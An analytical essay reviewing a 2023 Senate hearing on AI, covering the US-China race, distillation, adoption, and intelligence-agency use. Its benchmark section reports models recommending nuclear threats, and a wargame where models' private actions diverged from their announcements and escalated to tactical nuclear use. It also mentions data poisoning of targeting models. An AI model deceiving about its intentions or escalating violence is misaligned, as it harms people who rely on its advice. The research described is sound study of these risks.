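In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well on important tests as one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) recalled that the DeepSeek app shocked Silicon Valley and Wall Street because it rivalled American models at a fraction of the cost. LeCun wrote at the time that people should see R1 as a success for open models rather than for China, and that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and from Llama. His explanation supports both his view that openness speeds up progress and Warner's fear about who would benefit.

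"Years, not months" no longer described the gap. Chinese developers later produced the strongest open-weight models, and Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* reported a 2026 estimate that China was "100 days behind" at the frontier. That is one person's estimate, and there is no standard way to convert a difference in ability into days, but it is far smaller than the gap Ding described.

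Ding was right that the American lead would last, and Shen reported that China still lagged in computing power, the bottleneck Ding had stressed. But Ding seems to have overestimated how much censorship would hold China back. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), it has not stopped DeepSeek and other Chinese companies from building models that compete worldwide.

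Technology can now leak in both directions, since American companies can download Chinese model weights. The second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models altogether, according to the introduction to an interview by the Chinese site Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

### Distillation

At the hearing, Ding cited ChatGPT as a model that Chinese developers could not use. Distillation weakens that barrier. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This requires access to the stronger model's answers, which companies sell through APIs, but not to its weights. The technique is common and has legitimate uses. DeepSeek, for example, used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models built on Llama, and published the results.

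American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In August 2026, a month before a new round of accusations from Washington, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily accused the Americans of blaming China while distilling Chinese models themselves, in an editorial titled *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026).

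It is unclear how much distillation contributed to China's progress. A company that relied on distillation alone would tend to stay behind the model it copied, so distillation could help explain how China came so close without taking the lead.

The owner of an API can still look for suspicious patterns of questions and close accounts. But a banned customer may be able to buy access through somebody else, and the answers it has already collected remain useful. Keeping weights private makes copying slower and more expensive, but it is a weaker barrier than Ding's example suggested.

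### Adoption in 2026

By December 2025, 602 million people in China were using generative AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier. This was 42.8 percent of the population, compared with 54.6 percent in the United States, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). The Wire China (2026) also found that China had significantly lower adoption rates than the United States and other major markets. These overall figures do not support the view of the executives and investors in Shen's article that China was ahead in getting AI applications to everyday users.

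Ding's thesis is mainly about businesses, where the Chinese figures are more dramatic. China Innovation Watch reported that the share of industry using AI rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in one year. If that is accurate, a central part of the diffusion deficit is disappearing. But the figure comes from a market research firm by way of China's economic planning agency, and such a jump depends heavily on what counts as use, since a factory with one chatbot account might count the same as a factory run by AI.

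*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In 2024 a leading Chinese e-commerce platform built generative AI into software its sellers already used. The paper matches sellers who adopted the tools with similar ones who did not and compares how their sales changed. Among firms with annual sales below five million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent, and the smallest firms had the largest proportional gains.

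This is one platform in one industry, but it addresses the large "implementation gap" that Ding saw in China when he testified in 2023. Language models were not yet cheap and practical enough for small and medium-sized businesses. The platform avoided this problem by developing the tools centrally and delivering them ready to use. If more AI spreads this way, a shortage of engineers at ordinary firms will matter less than Ding's count of universities implied.

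The Chinese state is also pushing adoption. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard says local governments quickly turn central targets into their own mandates. The city of Liuzhou, for instance, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry's supply chains.

Guo and Xu (2026) reach a conclusion close to Ding's, for a different reason, in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. They argue that China's economic governance has trapped it in a cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. On this view, putting AI into more factories will not be enough, because a factory that cannot sell what it already makes gains little from making more.

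In both arguments, politics plays a large part in whether technology leads to growth. Ding set out his theory in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner titled his review of it "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". The review appeared in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

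Ding held to his view in an early 2026 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, which Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) partly reproduced. He contrasted a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades with the "innovation sprint" that many American security officials imagine. Electricity, he said, took four decades from the first dynamo to raise American productivity. On that timetable, DeepSeek's success and one year of Chinese adoption figures can neither refute nor confirm his theory.

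By then he was more critical of Washington. He agreed with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that slow adoption was holding the technology back, but he thought the administration had hurt America's ability to spread AI far more than it had helped. He compared its approach to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bled to death.

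## What intelligence agencies need in order to use AI

Jensen judged intelligence agencies much as Ding judged countries, by how widely they used a technology. In his written testimony, *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jensen (2023) argued that an agency's advantage would depend less on its algorithms than on its people, its bureaucracy and its data. He believed the agencies needed AI, and said a general or spy without a model would be as helpless as "a blind man in a bar fight". But he told the senators that he would say less about foreign threats than about how the United States could get AI wrong.

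### Jensen's three scenarios

Jensen asked the committee to imagine an analyst who uses an AI model to track Chinese military hackers. The model flags signs of new malware aimed at American infrastructure. The analyst disagrees but cannot explain why, because nobody has taught them statistics or data science. Jensen blamed training based on individual historical cases, which he said leaves people treating a model's output as "either sacred or evil". He did not say whether the analyst or the model was right, but either way, an official who has to choose between them can make little use of an objection the analyst cannot explain.

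Jensen's next scenario was a Cuban Missile Crisis in 2030, with every side using AI to read images, manage supplies and guess the enemy's intentions. AI would speed everything up just when leaders needed time to consult, and faked videos would add to the public pressure to act. The models would be at their least reliable, since they learn from the past and a crisis is by definition unusual. Jensen's team had run tabletop games on this subject for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction. He told Senator Bennet that leaders would be fine if they knew when to slow down.

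But Jensen also wanted agencies to keep retraining their models during a crisis, and warned that "slow adapters" would lose. Leaders can in principle take their time deciding while agencies update models quickly, but a president who waits a day may receive different advice and have trouble telling whether it changed because of the enemy or because of the retraining.

In the last scenario, American forces are hunting for mobile missile launchers. The enemy knows this and poisons the data so the models mistake a school bus for a launcher. Commanders then stop trusting the models even when they are correct. Jensen said being right 99 percent of the time might not be enough, because of the harm a single error could do.

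Suppose a model examines 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers, and classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly. It will find about ten launchers and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly nine out of ten warnings will be wrong even without sabotage. An analyst with some training in statistics would expect this, which is a good argument for Jensen's main remedy.

### Training, war games and contracts

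Jensen's written statement called for rank-and-file staff who understood basic data science and coding. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon doubted that agencies could realistically require their analysts to know advanced computer science. Jensen replied that analysts needed the basics of reasoning and cause and effect more than a doctorate. He wanted them to learn Socratic questioning, because someone who asks a language model leading questions will mostly get their own opinion back.

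He recommended war games for senior officials and for the officers who would use AI weapons. He said the people using a model needed practice, in addition to any fine-tuning of the model itself. A game can show that a person and a machine work badly together before anyone depends on them.

Jensen told Senator Heinrich that government data was scattered among offices whose officials blocked sharing without having the authority to do so. Because the agencies buy their own sensors, he proposed that every contract require vendors to supply data in compatible, standard formats. Heinrich thought this was probably the most foundational issue. The proposal is cheap compared with replacing old systems later. However, some barriers between databases exist to protect people's privacy, and the committee itself was created because of past surveillance abuses. Common formats make data easier to share,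 but they don't determine who should have access to it.

Jensen's best real example was Ukraine, where soldiers, volunteers and software engineers had built a battlefield information system called Delta and kept improving it during the war. They could move quickly because they were willing to fail. The example supports his case for experimentation, though an army fighting for survival can accept errors that an agency handling Americans' communications cannot.

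### Who answers for a mistake

Wyden asked LeCun who would be responsible if AI informed a surveillance decision and an agency illegally spied on an American. LeCun said the question was far outside his expertise. When Wyden asked how the accountability LeCun wanted from companies might apply to government, LeCun pointed to the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. He could not say which of them applied to the agencies.

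Jensen answered more fully when Wyden asked about intelligence analysis that turns out to be wrong. He said there must still be "one throat to choke", Senator King's phrase for a single accountable person. He expected agencies to create jobs for people who would certify that a model suited particular data and questions, and give a confidence level for its results. Certification would help establish who had approved a bad tool, but it would not cover an official who used a tool illegally, so Wyden's question about surveillance went unanswered.

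LeCun also told Wyden that language models are trained on publicly available data, not private user data, so there was "no possibility of any kind of privacy invasion from that". This was wrong, because public web pages contain personal details that a model can memorise. In 2020, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted names, telephone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on public web pages. A model can also help someone assemble scattered facts about a person into a profile. LeCun's answer also missed Wyden's question, which was about surveillance. If an agency gives a model intercepted messages to read, the use of those messages intrudes on privacy regardless of the model's training data.

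### Whether language models can reason and plan

The witnesses disagreed most clearly near the end of the hearing, when LeCun said he thought language models were too unreliable for the defence uses Jensen had described, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript. He said the models were good at poems but not at facts, and could neither reason nor plan. They could recall a plan from their training and adapt it, but he considered this closer to memory than to planning. He said the systems that could really plan did so only in games such as Go, poker and Diplomacy.

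Jensen answered that people underestimate how much military planning and intelligence analysis depend on finding information and discussing it. He said a language model could already help planners define a problem. He had watched officers use one to draft their "commander's intent", a commander's statement of an operation's purpose. They could also use it to compare their wording with examples from military history.

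LeCun was describing a machine that would work out what to do, while Jensen was describing an assistant that would help a person work it out. An assistant that makes mistakes can still be useful to someone who checks its work.

LeCun's description was fair in 2023 but is no longer true. By late 2026 language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. Such work requires reasoning and planning. LeCun had expected that ability to arrive over the next decade, in a very different kind of system. Developers achieved it within about three years, largely by training language models to work through a problem before answering and giving them tools. Better algorithms therefore mattered more than Jensen suggested when he emphasized people and bureaucracy.

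LeCun's complaint about factual errors has held up better. Leading models still make false statements and often guess when they do not know. Programmers can test a model's code and computers can check its proofs, but there is no such test for a report on what a foreign leader intends. Intelligence work is therefore one of the harder fields in which to catch a model's mistakes, and it still needs the trained analysts Jensen described.

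### War on a machine's advice

Rubio worried that a government might start a war because its AI indicated that the moment was right. He thought the danger was greatest in authoritarian states, where officials win promotion by telling leaders what they want to hear. A model given their reports would repeat the flattery and make it seem objective. Jensen agreed that the concern was real and hoped for quiet talks with such governments. But he was more worried about dictators who misjudge wars without AI, and cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He thought models might even help leaders make steadier decisions by giving them more data.

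Ding replied that accidents also happen in democracies. He mentioned Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking and identifying targets, and said the United States had accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner in the 1990s, killing 300 people. The cruiser *Vincennes* in fact shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Ding recommended keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what the machine proposes.

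His example shows the limits of keeping a human in the loop. On the *Vincennes*, the captain gave the order to fire. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A human check helps only if the person has the time and training to carry it out, which was Jensen's point about people.

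Rubio also feared that the United States would limit its own use of AI and then face an enemy that had not. Senator Rounds observed that some ships' defences already fire at incoming threats automatically because no person could react in time. Heinrich read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as permitting systems, not only defensive ones, that choose targets without a human in the loop. The directive, revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every shot. The United States had therefore not imposed the limit Rubio feared on the weapons that must react fastest. Decisions to go to war rarely have to be made in seconds, so keeping them under human control is much less of a disadvantage.

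Ding added that, as far as he knew, no leading military had deployed the latest civilian advances in AI at scale. He took this as a hopeful sign that there was still time to work out the risks.

### Language models in simulated crises

Jensen's group at CSIS has since tested what models recommend, working with Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the US military. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, March 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, recommended escalation significantly more often than others, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

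*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis or war must decide how far to escalate, and a model can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers placed different countries in the same situation, sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes, and put every question to eight models five times, with the options shuffled. This produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

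In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. On average, models picked a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

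The inconsistency is more troubling for anyone who wants to use such advice. A model gave the same answer on all five tries for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who wanted a particular answer could sometimes get it by asking again, which adds to Rubio's worry about flattery. Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers of the eight models but also chose nuclear use most often.

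Multiple-choice questions leave out most of diplomacy. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, instead had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games played over many turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced its next move and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

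The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. No model made a concession, although eight options allowed one. The models also showed some of the planning that LeCun had said was missing. Claude's actions usually matched its stated intentions while the stakes were low, but often went beyond them once the crisis turned nuclear.

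GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result fits Jensen's advice to slow a crisis down.

The two experiments give very different impressions of how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because Payne recorded whether a model used them at any point in a long game, while the benchmark counted single answers. Payne's models were also playing to win. Neither experiment included human players, so neither can show that models are more warlike than people, although Payne cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. An agency would have to test the exact system it planned to use, in its intended role.

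### Adoption since 2023

The agencies began with the modest uses that Jensen had defended. By May 2024 thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises unclassified and commercially available material, cites its sources and answers follow-up questions. Jensen and colleagues noted in 2025 that the State Department had set up a hub to encourage staff to experiment with AI. Nine days after the hearing, the National Security Agency announced an AI Security Center to protect American systems from attack and theft.

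In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said it was sending out certain AI-generated products that "no human hands" had touched. The agency labelled them as AI-generated, but the practice leaves less room for analysts to disagree. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its staff access to Google's Gemini through a service called GenAI.mil.

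In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, President Biden told the agencies to adopt AI more quickly. An accompanying framework barred them from issuing analysis based solely on AI without warning the reader, and from removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The warning partly answered Wyden, because policymakers would know what they were reading, though not who would answer for an error. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues.

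Congress has worked mainly through the yearly Intelligence Authorization Act. The act passed in December 2025 included provisions on how the agencies develop, buy and use AI. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill, whose priorities include AI and oversight reforms, as Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

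### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Warner asked the witnesses about contracting barriers, but nobody at the hearing discussed what would happen if a supplier objected to how the government used its model. Anthropic's Claude became available to intelligence and defence agencies in late 2024 through the data company Palantir. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused because of its concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones.

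In February President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. That decision let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

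Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. The developer's control over a closed model, which Ding had valued, lets a company refuse the Pentagon as well as a Chinese user. With open weights, an agency could avoid this problem by running its own copy of a model. Meta had already exempted American agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use in November 2024. But an agency with its own copy would also be free of the developer's limits on surveillance and weapons, and would be constrained only by the law and its own rules.

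Those rules are still unsettled. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in summer 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but a committee vote does not bind the Pentagon.
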